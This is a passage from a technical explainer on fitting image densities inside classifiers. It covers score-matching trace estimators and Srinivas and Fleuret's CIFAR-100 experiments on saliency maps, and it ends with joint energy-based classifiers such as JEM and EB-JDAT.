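Suppose $H$ has −1 and −3 on its diagonal and 0.5 in the other two entries, so its trace is −4. Let each entry of $v$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently. If the signs agree, $v^\top Hv$ is −3, and if they differ it is −5. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is −4, which equals the trace.

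Computing $v^\top H v$ takes two gradient operations per draw, whatever the size of the image, and doesn't require building $H$. The first operation computes the gradient, and the gradient's dot product with $v$ is a single number. The second differentiates that number, and the dot product of the result with $v$ gives $v^\top H v$.

Song and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loss from another direction. Their sliced score matching projects the two scores onto a random direction and compares the projections, which are single numbers. Integration by parts then gives

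$$\mathbb{E}\Big[v^\top\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x)\,v+\tfrac12\big(v^\top\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Using $M$ directions per image requires $M+1$ gradient operations. For any $M$, the estimate provably converges to the right parameters, given enough data and a model that can represent the true density. In practice, one direction was often enough. Replacing the second term with the exact squared gradient reduces the noise and turns the loss into ordinary score matching with Hutchinson's estimator.

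On the handwritten digits, this version reached a score-matching loss (lower is better) of −8,054 on test images, against −2,428 for the plain sliced version and −579 for a network trained by maximum likelihood. But the maximum-likelihood network assigned the test images much higher probability, with a log-likelihood of −791 against −3,355. Song and colleagues attributed the mismatch between the two measures to a model that could not represent the data exactly. A low score-matching loss is therefore weak evidence that a classifier's implicit density is good overall.

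Training can use one draw per image because the errors in these noisy estimates average out over thousands of images and updates. Estimating a single trace accurately takes many more draws. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) puts the number at roughly 350 to keep the error under 10% with 90% probability.

The remaining computation comes from training, which has to differentiate the penalty once more with respect to the weights. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Learning of Generative Models via Finite-Difference Score Matching*, report that sliced score matching takes up to 25 times the computing time and 4 times the memory of directly optimising the log-likelihood. The differentiation steps also have to run one after another, so extra processors help little.

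### The Taylor estimator and its noise

Srinivas and Fleuret removed the second derivatives from the computation. For a small random step $v$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+v)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^\top v+\tfrac12 v^\top\nabla^2 f(x)\,v$$

If the entries of $v$ have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the middle term averages to zero and the last one averages to $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace. So

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(x)\big)\approx\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+v)-f(x)\big]$$

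Training has already computed $f(x)$ for the cross-entropy, so the trace costs one extra forward pass per draw and no backward pass.

The middle term averages to zero but can be large in a single draw. For example, let $f(x)=-\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ in two dimensions, where the trace is −2 everywhere, with $x=(3,0)$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The draw $v=(0.1,0)$ lowers $f$ from −4.5 to −4.805. Multiplying the difference, −0.305, by 200 gives a trace estimate of −61. The opposite draw, $(-0.1,0)$, gives +59.

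Srinivas and Fleuret calculated that, for quadratic functions, the variance exceeds that of Hutchinson's estimator by at most $4\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2/\sigma^2$. In the example this bound is 3,600, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 60, compared with 2 for Hutchinson's estimator with Gaussian draws. A larger $\sigma$ would reduce the noise but make the Taylor expansion less accurate. A smaller gradient also reduces the noise, without that drawback. At $x=(0,0)$, where the gradient is zero, the same draw gives −1. Because score matching also penalises the squared gradient, Srinivas and Fleuret expect the noise to be low in practice.

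This argument is limited because, when the model fits the data perfectly, the average squared gradient equals minus the average trace (integration by parts again), so a good density model with strong curvature must also have large gradients. Having many pixels helps more. For standard normal data with 3,072 coordinates, the trace is −3,072 and the extra noise at $\sigma=0.1$ has a standard deviation of about 1,100, or 36% of the trace's magnitude. Averaging over a batch of images reduces the noise further.

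Pang and colleagues average each draw with its opposite, using $f(x+v)+f(x-v)-2f(x)$, so that the linear terms, which caused the problem, cancel exactly. The draws that gave −61 and +59 now average to −1, which is what Hutchinson's estimator would give for the same direction. The average over all directions is still −2. This requires a second extra forward pass, which can run in parallel with the first. Applied to sliced score matching, their method made training more than 2.5 times faster, with comparable results.

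### Newer estimators

Later work has looked for further savings, mostly for generative models. *Local Curvature Smoothing with Stein's Identity for Efficient Score Matching* (2024) averages the objective over Gaussian noise around each image and then eliminates the trace. Stein's identity, another form of integration by parts, makes this possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f(x+v)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[v^\top\nabla f(x+v)\big]$$

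The right-hand side contains only a first derivative. It is still noisy. For the point and the draw that gave −61, it gives −31.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) use an estimator named Hutch++ in *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling*. Hutch++ first finds a few directions that account for the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, computes their share of the trace exactly, and estimates the rest with random projections. Finding the directions requires a matrix decomposition, which they reuse over several steps to save time. They tested the method on simulations, time-series forecasts and image generation, but not on classifier explanations.

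Hutch++ may not transfer well to a classifier's penalty. With $m$ matrix-vector products, the variance is guaranteed to be at most $2/m$ times the squared trace for Hutchinson's estimator and $18/(m(m-3))$ times the squared trace for Hutch++. The second bound is lower only when $m$ exceeds 12, and score-matching penalties typically use one draw. The bound for Hutch++ also assumes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, but the Hessian of a logit can have negative ones. Hutch++ gains most when a few directions dominate, and if CIFAR photographs vary along only about 128 of 3,072 dimensions, their log-density is steep along the other 2,944, which is far more than a few.

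*Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* obtains a trace from a single network evaluation, but its method is for diffusion models. For a classifier, pairing each draw with its opposite looks like the easier improvement, since it needs only another forward pass.

### Collapse on finite data

Hyvärinen's formula is an average over the whole distribution, but training uses only a finite set of images. Suppose the data consist of a single point at 0, and the logit is again $f(x)=-ax^2/2$. The gradient at 0 is zero for every $a$, so the loss is $-a$. As $a$ grows, the loss falls without limit and the implicit density narrows toward a spike at 0.

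A flexible network can form a sharp spike in its log-density at every training image. At the top of each spike the gradient is zero, so the squared-gradient term adds nothing, while the trace of the Hessian goes to minus infinity as the spike sharpens. Srinivas and Fleuret ran into this collapse when they trained with the plain score-matching objective.

A standard remedy is to add noise to the inputs. In the example, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ turns the point into a small Gaussian, the loss becomes $-a+\sigma^2a^2/2$, and the minimum is at $a=1/\sigma^2$. Srinivas and Fleuret report that noise did not help in their case, but give no reason. The limit of $1/\sigma^2$ may have been too loose. With $\sigma=0.1$, it is 100 per coordinate, which allows a trace as low as −307,200 for a CIFAR photograph.

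They added a small penalty on the squared trace instead. For the single point at 0, the loss becomes $-a+\mu a^2$, which has its minimum at $a=1/(2\mu)$, or 5,000 with their value of $\mu=10^{-4}$. For images, the same calculation applies to the trace as a whole, so sharper spikes no longer lower the loss once the trace reaches −5,000, an average of about −1.6 per coordinate in a CIFAR photograph.

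This remedy distorts the density that the network learns. For standard normal data in $D$ dimensions, the combined loss is

$$-Da+\tfrac12Da^2+\mu D^2a^2$$

and its minimum is at $a=1/(1+2\mu D)$ instead of 1. With $D=3{,}072$ and $\mu=10^{-4}$ that is 0.62, so the model's score is 38% too short everywhere. For Gaussian data of any shape, the shrinkage is the same in every direction, so a saliency map would look unchanged. Photographs are not Gaussian, and there the distortion may also change the direction of the gradient.

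Weakening this term can greatly reduce accuracy. In Srinivas and Fleuret's search over settings on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, lowering $\mu$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ cut accuracy from 72% to 34% at one penalty strength and from 65% to 9% at a higher one.

### The full loss

For an image $x$ with label $i$, Srinivas and Fleuret train on

$$\underbrace{\ell(f(x),i)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\lambda\Big(\underbrace{h(x)}_{\text{trace estimate}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\lVert\nabla f_i(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{squared gradient}}+\underbrace{\mu\,h(x)^2}_{\text{stabiliser}}\Big)$$

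$$h(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\big]$$

The main experiment uses $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and $\mu=10^{-4}$. The first forward pass gives the logits and the cross-entropy, and a second, on a noisy copy of the image, gives $h$. A backward pass to the pixels gives the gradient. Training then differentiates the whole sum with respect to the weights. Because the sum contains a gradient, this step involves second derivatives, even though computing $h$ does not.

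Suppose the dog photograph has a cross-entropy of 0.17, a trace estimate of −40 and a squared gradient of 50. The terms in brackets are −40, 25 and 0.16, which add up to −14.84. Multiplying this sum by $\lambda$ gives about −0.015, which lowers the loss to 0.155. The penalty is small compared with the cross-entropy here, but its influence grows when the classifier is confident and the cross-entropy is close to zero.

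Noise in $h$ makes the stabiliser add a second penalty on the gradient. The average of $h^2$ is the squared trace plus the variance of $h$, and with one draw this variance includes $4\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2$. The added penalty therefore has weight $4\mu/\sigma^2$, on top of the ½ already in the loss. At $\mu=10^{-4}$ and $\sigma=0.1$ the added weight is only 0.04, but at $\sigma=0.01$ it is 4, which makes the total gradient penalty nine times as strong as the ½ term alone. More draws, or pairs of opposite draws, would reduce the effect.

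The loss also needs a network with curvature. Most image classifiers use the activation function ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$. Its graph is two straight lines, so a network built from ReLUs and linear layers is itself linear in small pieces. Its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and so is the trace. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced ReLU with softplus:

$$\operatorname{softplus}(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

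With $\beta=10$, as in their experiments, softplus is close to ReLU except near zero. At $z=1$ both are 1 to five decimal places, while at $z=0$ softplus is 0.07 and its second derivative peaks at 2.5. The Taylor estimator can return a nonzero value for ReLU, because a random step can cross the kink. For a single ReLU at $z=0$, with step size $\sigma=0.1$, it averages 8. This average grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, so it doesn't estimate any second derivative. Pang and colleagues also suggest softplus, together with average pooling, to keep the whole network smooth.

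### Gradient-norm regularization

Removing both terms that contain $h$ leaves only the squared gradient, a penalty known as gradient-norm regularization. It needs no random draws or stabiliser, and it works with ReLU. Exact score matching reduces to this penalty for a ReLU network because the trace is zero at almost every image.

Without the trace, the penalty does not reward a peak at the data. On its own it would make every logit flat, as $a=0$ does in the one-dimensional example, and only the cross-entropy prevents this. The penalty would still remove a teapot from the logit gradients, because it penalises large gradients on every image, but it would not move those gradients towards the score of the data.

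Srinivas and Fleuret used gradient-norm regularization as a baseline, with the same $\lambda$ of $10^{-3}$. Comparing it with the full penalty shows how much the trace term contributes, and so whether cleaner maps require a density model or only smaller gradients.

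## The 2021 experiment on CIFAR: samples, maps and accuracy

To test their hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer ResNet, a common image classifier, in four ways on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. They presented the work in a 2021 talk at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. All four networks use softplus, so their training differs only in the terms added to the cross-entropy loss.

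### Making the density worse on purpose

One network had no extra loss term, another had the full score-matching penalty, and a third had only that penalty's squared-gradient term. The fourth had a penalty that Srinivas and Fleuret call anti-score matching. Score matching rewards a low trace of the Hessian, which puts a peak in the implicit density at each photograph, whereas anti-score matching rewards a high trace, which puts a dip there. Srinivas and Fleuret capped the reward at a trace of 1,000 because the trace could otherwise rise without limit. With their weight of $10^{-4}$, the term can lower the loss by at most 0.1.

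Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to each pixel changes the logit by $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace on average, if the curvature stays the same over that distance. With a trace of 1,000, the logit rises by 5, so a noisy copy of a dog photograph would have about 150 times the density of the photograph itself under the model.

The effect on the gradient follows from the integration by parts behind score matching:

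$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f_i(x)^\top\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f_i(x)\big]$$

If the trace averaged over images of class $i$ is positive, the logit gradient points, on average, against the score of the data.

In the slides for their talk, Srinivas and Fleuret say the test requires gradients to become more interpretable when brought closer to the score and less interpretable when moved away from it. Cleaner maps after score matching would be weak evidence on their own, since many penalties make a network smoother and might make its gradients look cleaner. The hypothesis also predicts that maps get worse when the density does, even if the classifier stays accurate. This prediction could have failed, for example because a gradient pointing exactly opposite to the score would give the same saliency map as the score if the map discards signs.

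### Accuracy and samples

| Training | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Test accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | $10^{-3}$ | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score matching | $10^{-4}$ | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm regularization | $10^{-3}$ | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The GAN-test measures how recognisable a network's generated images are. Each image starts as a random input, and its pixels are repeatedly changed in the direction that raises the logit of a chosen class. An independently trained classifier then labels the images, and the GAN-test score is the percentage it assigns to the intended class. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. Shmelkov and colleagues devised the test in 2018 for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator.

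In the table, anti-score matching gave a classifier 2.7 points more accurate than score matching did, but its images were far less recognisable. This supports the claim that the quality of logit gradients can vary separately from accuracy. The score-matching network's 5.8-point drop in accuracy is too large to be explained by the choice of test photographs, because the sampling error with 10,000 photographs is about 0.4 points.

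Images can score high on the GAN-test without looking good. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that none of the samples are realistic, although those from the score-matching and gradient-norm networks are smoother and less noisy. The test also doesn't measure variety, so a network that repeatedly produced one recognisable dog would score as well as one that produced many different dogs. The separate classifier may also respond to the same odd textures as the network under test, which would explain how even the standard network reaches 59%.

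The paper and its poster are also slightly inconsistent about the procedure. The paper describes plain gradient ascent, which climbs to the peaks of the implicit density. On the poster, Srinivas and Fleuret attribute the same four figures to Langevin sampling, which adds noise at each step so that the images are spread over the density.

More importantly, the GAN-test follows the gradient from random inputs to a peak, whereas a saliency map uses the gradient at a photograph, so a network could do well at one and badly at the other.

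### Noisy photographs and their density

The other check on the implicit density stays close to real photographs. The unknown constant $Z$ cancels when one divides the density of a noisy copy by that of the original:

$$\frac{p_\theta(x+\eta\mid y=i)}{p_\theta(x\mid y=i)}=e^{f_i(x+\eta)-f_i(x)}$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise. A good density model should give a ratio below 1, since noisy photographs are rarer than clean ones. Srinivas and Fleuret plotted this ratio, averaged over the whole dataset, against the amount of noise.

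The standard network gave noisy inputs a higher density than real ones. Cross-entropy allows this because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss. Suppose noise changes the dog photograph's logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 5, 4.5 and 4. The dog probability falls from 84% to 51%, which is a sensible response to noise. But the dog logit rises by 2, so the implicit density of dogs is e² ≈ 7.4 times higher at the noisy copy.

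The finding is a problem for the conjecture that ordinary training brings the implicit density fairly close to the data density. An implicit density that is higher for noise than for photographs is badly wrong in at least some directions, yet the maps of standard networks still have some structure.

With anti-score matching, the ratio rose more steeply, and less noise was enough to raise it. Score matching and gradient-norm regularization both improved on the standard network. The difference between these two is clearer in an earlier version of the paper, *Gradient Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). In that version, only the score-matching network, out of four, gave noisy inputs a lower density than real ones, while the gradient-norm network still gave very noisy inputs a higher density.

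For two of the networks, this result is close to a check that training worked. The trace estimate in the penalty is the change in the logit under small noise, multiplied by $2/\sigma^2$, so score matching directly pushes the ratio down and anti-score matching pushes it up. The result is a real test only when the noise is larger than the penalty used in training. Gradient-norm regularization has no such term, but it flattens the logits, and a perfectly flat logit gives a ratio of 1 at every noise level, so a network trained this way could improve on the standard network without learning anything about photographs.

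Averaging the ratio could also be misleading. If nine photographs had a ratio of 0.5 and one had a ratio of 20, the average would be 2.45, even though noise lowered the density for nine of the ten photographs.

In the earlier version, Srinivas and Fleuret also followed a standard network through training and found that its density got worse, since less and less noise was enough to raise it. They suggested that stopping training early might give ordinary networks their structured gradients. The published paper instead mentions an implicit penalty on large gradients.

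### The gradient images

Srinivas and Fleuret drew the logit gradients of all four networks for the same photographs. They judged the gradients of the score-matching and gradient-norm networks to be much better aligned with the images than the standard network's, and the anti-score-matching network's to be the noisiest. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10. Their pixel perturbation tests gave a similar ordering of the networks.

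Such judgements are fragile. In the earlier version, Srinivas and Fleuret looked at a similar set of images and saw no clear difference between the standard network and the one trained with anti-score matching. The networks may have differed between versions (anti-score matching had an accuracy of 76.56% in the earlier one). But the test is demanding because the hypothesis also predicts that a worse density gives worse maps, and at first that prediction had no visible support.

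The improvement from score matching and from gradient-norm regularization is easier to see, and both versions report it. Still, the people judging the images knew which network each one came from and had a hypothesis about the answer. The paper includes no ratings by other viewers. Ross and Doshi-Velez collected ratings from human subjects in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their subjects found adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a classifier err, more interpretable when the network had a gradient penalty.

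Srinivas and colleagues instead measured the resemblance in 2023 with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to score how similar two images look. LPIPS removes the viewer's bias, but it still measures how a gradient looks and not what the classifier depends on.

### Twenty settings of the penalty

The 5.8-point loss of accuracy belongs to one choice of the penalty's weight $\lambda$ and the stabiliser's weight $\mu$. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret report 20 combinations on CIFAR-100. The first table gives the test accuracy in percent:

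| $\lambda$ | $\mu=10^{-2}$ | $\mu=10^{-3}$ | $\mu=10^{-4}$ | $\mu=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 48.68 | 64.57 | 64.75 | 9.08 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 64.64 | 71.37 | 72.34 | 34.46 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 69.85 | 73.97 | 75.65 | 72.97 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 73.29 | 75.37 | 76.40 | 74.80 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 75.43 | 75.90 | 76.77 | 75.91 |

The second gives the GAN-test for the same settings, also in percent:

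| $\lambda$ | $\mu=10^{-2}$ | $\mu=10^{-3}$ | $\mu=10^{-4}$ | $\mu=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 51.60 | 58.90 | 76.46 | 0.97 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 56.78 | 40.72 | 73.39 | 3.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 41.30 | 72.07 | 79.39 | 61.52 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 68.94 | 85.64 | 63.96 | 78.41 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 82.81 | 66.11 | 65.91 | 65.52 |

Accuracy rises in every column as the penalty gets weaker, and in every row it is highest at $\mu=10^{-4}$, so much of the accuracy loss in the main experiment is avoidable. Srinivas and Fleuret pick out $\lambda=10^{-5}$ and $\mu=10^{-3}$ as the best combination. It gives an accuracy of 75.37%, a loss of 2.6 points, and a GAN-test score of 85.64%, the highest in the second table. They add that a longer schedule or a different learning rate might improve the results.

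The GAN-test is much less regular. Along the row $\lambda=10^{-5}$ it goes from 68.94% to 85.64%, then down to 63.96% and back up to 78.41%, while accuracy stays between 73% and 76%. At $\lambda=10^{-6}$, where the penalty has a thousandth of its weight in the main experiment, three cells lie between 65.5% and 66.1% and the fourth is at 82.81%. A tenfold change in one small term seems unlikely to matter this much. The result more likely depends heavily on chance, such as the random starting weights, although the table alone is not enough to prove it.

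The main setting appears twice in the paper, with an accuracy of 72.20% and a GAN-test of 72.75% in the main experiment, and 72.34% and 73.39% in the sweep. The accuracies differ by 14 test photographs out of 10,000, so the two evaluations did not use identical weights, though they could have used two stages of a single training run. If the runs were separate and the GAN-test had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, two results would be this close only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the GAN-test is stable at this setting, but it comes from a single pair of results.

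Repeated training with different random seeds would settle the matter, but the paper reports neither repeated seeds nor error bars. In the earlier version, Srinivas and Fleuret report 67.90% for score matching at the same $\lambda$, more than four points below the published figure, which also hints at how much results can vary. The training code may have changed between versions, though, so chance may not explain the whole gap.

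The 85.64% is also the highest of 20 GAN-test results from the same sweep used to choose this setting, so some of its lead is probably luck, and a rerun would probably score lower. The setting $\lambda=\mu=10^{-4}$, with an accuracy of 75.65% and a GAN-test of 79.39%, looks like a safer guide to what the method can do, though its results may also be partly luck.

The sweep only partly supports the idea that more score matching gives better samples. At $\mu=10^{-4}$, the three stronger penalties give 73% to 79% and the two weaker ones 64% and 66%, which fits this idea. But at $\mu=10^{-2}$, the two weakest penalties do best. The stabiliser may be the reason. For standard normal data, it shortens the learned score to 62% of its proper length at $\mu=10^{-4}$, but to only 1.6% at $\mu=10^{-2}$. A strong penalty with a heavy stabiliser would then train the network towards a nearly flat density.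 However, this explanation is post hoc, and the best result, at $\mu=10^{-3}$, does not fit it especially well.

### The success of gradient-norm regularization

At the main setting, gradient-norm regularization had a higher GAN-test score than score matching, 80.07% against 72.75%, although score matching was expected to produce the best density model. Gradient-norm regularization also lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.8 for score matching.

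Srinivas and Fleuret call this surprising. They infer that networks with a gradient-norm penalty implicitly model the density without being trained to do so, and they leave the reason as an open question. They recommend against using logit gradients for interpretation, but if there is no alternative, they advise training the network with either penalty.

The inference depends on the GAN-test measuring density. The density ratios in the earlier version suggest the opposite, because the gradient-norm network there still assigned higher density to very noisy inputs than to real ones. If its density is worse and its maps are just as clean, clean maps don't require a good density.

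Smoothness could explain the results equally well. Score matching and gradient-norm regularization both penalise large gradients, which tends to make a network respond smoothly to its input. Anti-score matching rewards strong curvature and has no term to keep the gradients small. Ranking the four networks by smoothness would therefore give much the same order as ranking them by the quality of their density. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it includes neither a smooth network with a bad density nor a rough one with a good density.

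Small gradients could plausibly help even without a density model. The penalty shrinks every entry of the gradient, and cross-entropy counteracts this only where changing the pixels helps to separate the classes. The remaining gradient is probably related to the class, so changing an image along it should produce one that another classifier recognises. If so, the gradient-norm network's maps are clean because they have lost what classification did not need. Score matching should instead add the regularities of photographs in general, so two maps that look equally clean could mean different things.

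The ranking of the two penalties is uncertain. The 7.3-point gap is smaller than many of the differences between neighbouring settings in the sweep, and 3 of the 20 score-matching settings are within a point of the gradient-norm network or above it. But Srinivas and Fleuret report only one weight for the gradient-norm penalty, so comparing it with the best of 20 would unfairly favour score matching.

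Older results on gradient penalties do not settle the question either. The penalty in the 2017 paper *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* acts on gradients of a cross-entropy, which depends only on the probabilities. It therefore does not constrain a function added equally to all the logits, while the penalty in the CIFAR experiment shrinks that function's gradient too. Even the simpler penalty in the 2017 paper made each batch take slightly more than twice as long.

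### After 2021

A non-exhaustive search for later work found no independent replication of the four-way comparison and no use of this score-matching penalty on larger images. Apart from the authors' own repetition on CIFAR-10, the evidence is a 2021 result from one research group, using one network design and photographs of 32 by 32 pixels.

Later research on the same idea used other methods. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) takes target gradients from a diffusion model, so training no longer needs a trace estimate. Srinivas and colleagues later worked with photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, where they trained networks for robustness and used the score only to judge the gradients.

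Larger images would also need new settings. At 224 by 224 pixels, with the stabiliser at $\mu=10^{-4}$, the calculation for standard normal data gives a learned score with only 3% of the correct length. Weakening the stabiliser would correct this, but on CIFAR-100 the networks whose accuracy collapsed were those with the weakest stabiliser and a strong penalty.

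## Classifiers trained jointly as energy-based models or denoisers

Score matching is one way to fit the density inside a classifier. In 2019, Grathwohl and colleagues used maximum likelihood instead, which meant comparing photographs with images drawn from the classifier itself. Later researchers trained the classifier's gradient to remove noise from images. Most of this work aimed to build classifiers that could also generate images or resist attacks, and readable gradients were at best a hoped-for side effect. The results still matter for saliency maps because they show how well a classifier can model its data and how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

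### Maximum likelihood with sampled images

Grathwohl and colleagues call their classifier a joint energy-based model, or JEM. An energy is minus an unnormalised log-density, so likely images have low energy. When the logits double as log-densities, the energy of an image is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

Training maximises the joint log-probability of each photograph and its label, which splits into two terms:

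$$\log p_\theta(x,y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log p_\theta(x)$$

The first term is minus the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is $-E(x)-\log Z$, and nobody can compute $Z$. But training needs only the derivative with respect to the weights, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is an average over images $\hat x$ drawn from the model:

$$\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\partial E(\hat x)}{\partial\theta}\right]-\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

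Each update therefore lowers the energy of photographs and raises the energy of the model's own samples. Suppose only two images, A and B, are possible, and A makes up 80% of the data. A model that starts with equal energies draws A half of the time. The update lowers A's energy with weight 0.8 and raises it with weight 0.5, so the energy falls and A becomes more probable. The two effects cancel once the model also draws A 80% of the time.

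The samples come from Langevin dynamics, a procedure that moves an image uphill in log-density while adding a little random noise at each step:

$$\hat x\leftarrow\hat x+\alpha\,\nabla\log\sum_j e^{f_j(\hat x)}+s\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\alpha$ is the step size and $s$ is the noise level. One training update goes as follows:

1. Compute the cross-entropy on a batch of labelled photographs.
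2. Take images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing each with uniform noise with a probability of 5%.
3. Move these images by 20 Langevin steps.
4. Add $E(x)-E(\hat x)$ to the cross-entropy, adjust the weights to reduce the sum, and put the new samples back in the buffer.

Both parts of the loss have the same weight (a 2026 study varies the generative share).

For the dog photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the energy is −3.17, and its derivatives with respect to the logits are minus the probabilities, or −0.84, −0.11 and −0.04. These sum to −1, so the energy term shifts the average of the logits, which cross-entropy does not change. Adding the derivatives of the cross-entropy gives −1 for dog and 0 for cat and horse. Minimizing the combined loss at the photograph therefore raises only the dog logit, and the samples keep it from rising indefinitely.

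In a correct Langevin sampler with $\alpha=1$, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.41. Grathwohl and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so noise of that size would swamp the image. They used a standard deviation of 0.01 instead, as other researchers had done in similar work, and they acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler.

This shortcut could affect saliency maps. For Gaussian data, a sampler with these settings that ran to convergence would reproduce the data only if the model's score were 1/20,000 of its correct length. JEM's sampling runs average about 400 steps and don't converge, so the real factor is unknown, but there is no reason to expect it to be 1. Cross-entropy determines the scale of the class-probability gradient, while the scale of the marginal score depends partly on the sampler. A logit map combines the two, so their proportions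 could change with a sampler setting unrelated to the classifier's decisions or the photographs.

### What JEM gained and what it cost

On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary Wide ResNet classifier. The Wide ResNet uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output with statistics from the current batch. JEM omits it so that each image always gives the same output. Without batch normalisation, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to 93.6%. Compared with this matched baseline, the generative term lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, from 74.2% to 72.2%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, JEM reached 96.7%, slightly above the matched baseline's 96.6%.

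When Grathwohl and colleagues split the joint probability into $\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)$ instead of $\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%. The sampler's errors then affect the class probabilities, while in the original split they affect only $\log p(x)$, and cross-entropy trains the class probabilities exactly.

Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier, so an update with 20 steps takes some 20 times as much. Training a JEM took about 36 hours on one graphics card. Without the buffer, training needed at least 80 steps per update and still diverged eventually. With the buffer, a sample occasionally had such a high energy that its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others, which ruined the network. Neither clipping gradients nor ignoring unusual samples fixed this without hurting the results. The usual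 remedy was to go back to a saved copy of the network and restart with a different random seed. Samples that had been in the buffer for a short time nearly always looked like frogs, and old ones like cars.

JEM's density estimates were better than those of earlier hybrid models, but still crude. Given a random CIFAR-10 photograph and a random image of a house number, JEM assigned the higher density to the photograph 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier's confidence, which needs no density model, separated the two datasets better and was higher for the photograph 89% of the time.

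Grathwohl and colleagues also found that, within each class, the generated images with the highest density had white backgrounds and centred objects, while those with the lowest density had colourful backgrounds, such as forests. The 100 highest-density images overall were all cars. If the density near real photographs behaves the same way, the marginal score at a photograph of a dog in a forest would tend to push the forest towards white. A logit map would then highlight the forest whether or not it affected the choice of "dog".

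Starting from noise, Grathwohl and colleagues changed an image until the network gave "car" a probability above 90%. With an ordinary classifier the result was still unstructured noise, but with JEM parts of cars were visible. Because this procedure raises a class probability rather than a logit, a function added equally to all the logits cannot directly explain the difference. The result is an encouraging sign that joint training changed what the classifier itself responds to, at least far from real photographs.

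### Combining energy and adversarial training

JEM is now mainly of historical interest, because later variants are faster, more stable and more accurate. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists two of them, JEM++ and SADAJEM, alongside the original. It measures robustness by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, and image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples.

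| Model, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM (2019) | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++ (2021) | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| SADAJEM (2023) | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| EB-JDAT (2025) | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

SADAJEM is almost as accurate as the same network with standard training (96.10%), and its samples are much better than JEM's. On CIFAR-10 at least, an energy-based classifier no longer has to give up much accuracy. The 4.28% for the original JEM also shows that it is less robust than Grathwohl and colleagues reported, as their tests used older attacks on 300 photographs.

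EB-JDAT, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduce, combines an energy-based model with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. They model photographs $x$, altered copies $\tilde x$ and labels together:

$$p_\theta(x,\tilde x,y)=p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x,x)\,p_\theta(\tilde x\mid x)\,p_\theta(x)$$

The first factor leads to a cross-entropy loss, and the last needs Langevin samples, as in JEM. The middle factor is new. For each photograph, training takes five steps to search for a slightly altered copy with a high energy, then reduces the energy difference between the copy and the original.

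The motivation came from measuring this difference in existing networks. Under attack, the energy rose by 10.18 on average in a standard network, 5.93 in JEM, 1.46 in a network with ordinary adversarial training and 0.89 in EB-JDAT. The energy here is minus a logit, and to first order the logit changes by the dot product of the alteration and the logit gradient. Smaller differences therefore suggest smaller gradients, or at least gradients that are harder to exploit. JEM roughly halved the difference without being trained on adversarial images. Joint training thus seems to make a network both smoother and a better density model. Either effect could explain clean maps, and the CIFAR-100 experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret could not separate the two explanations either.

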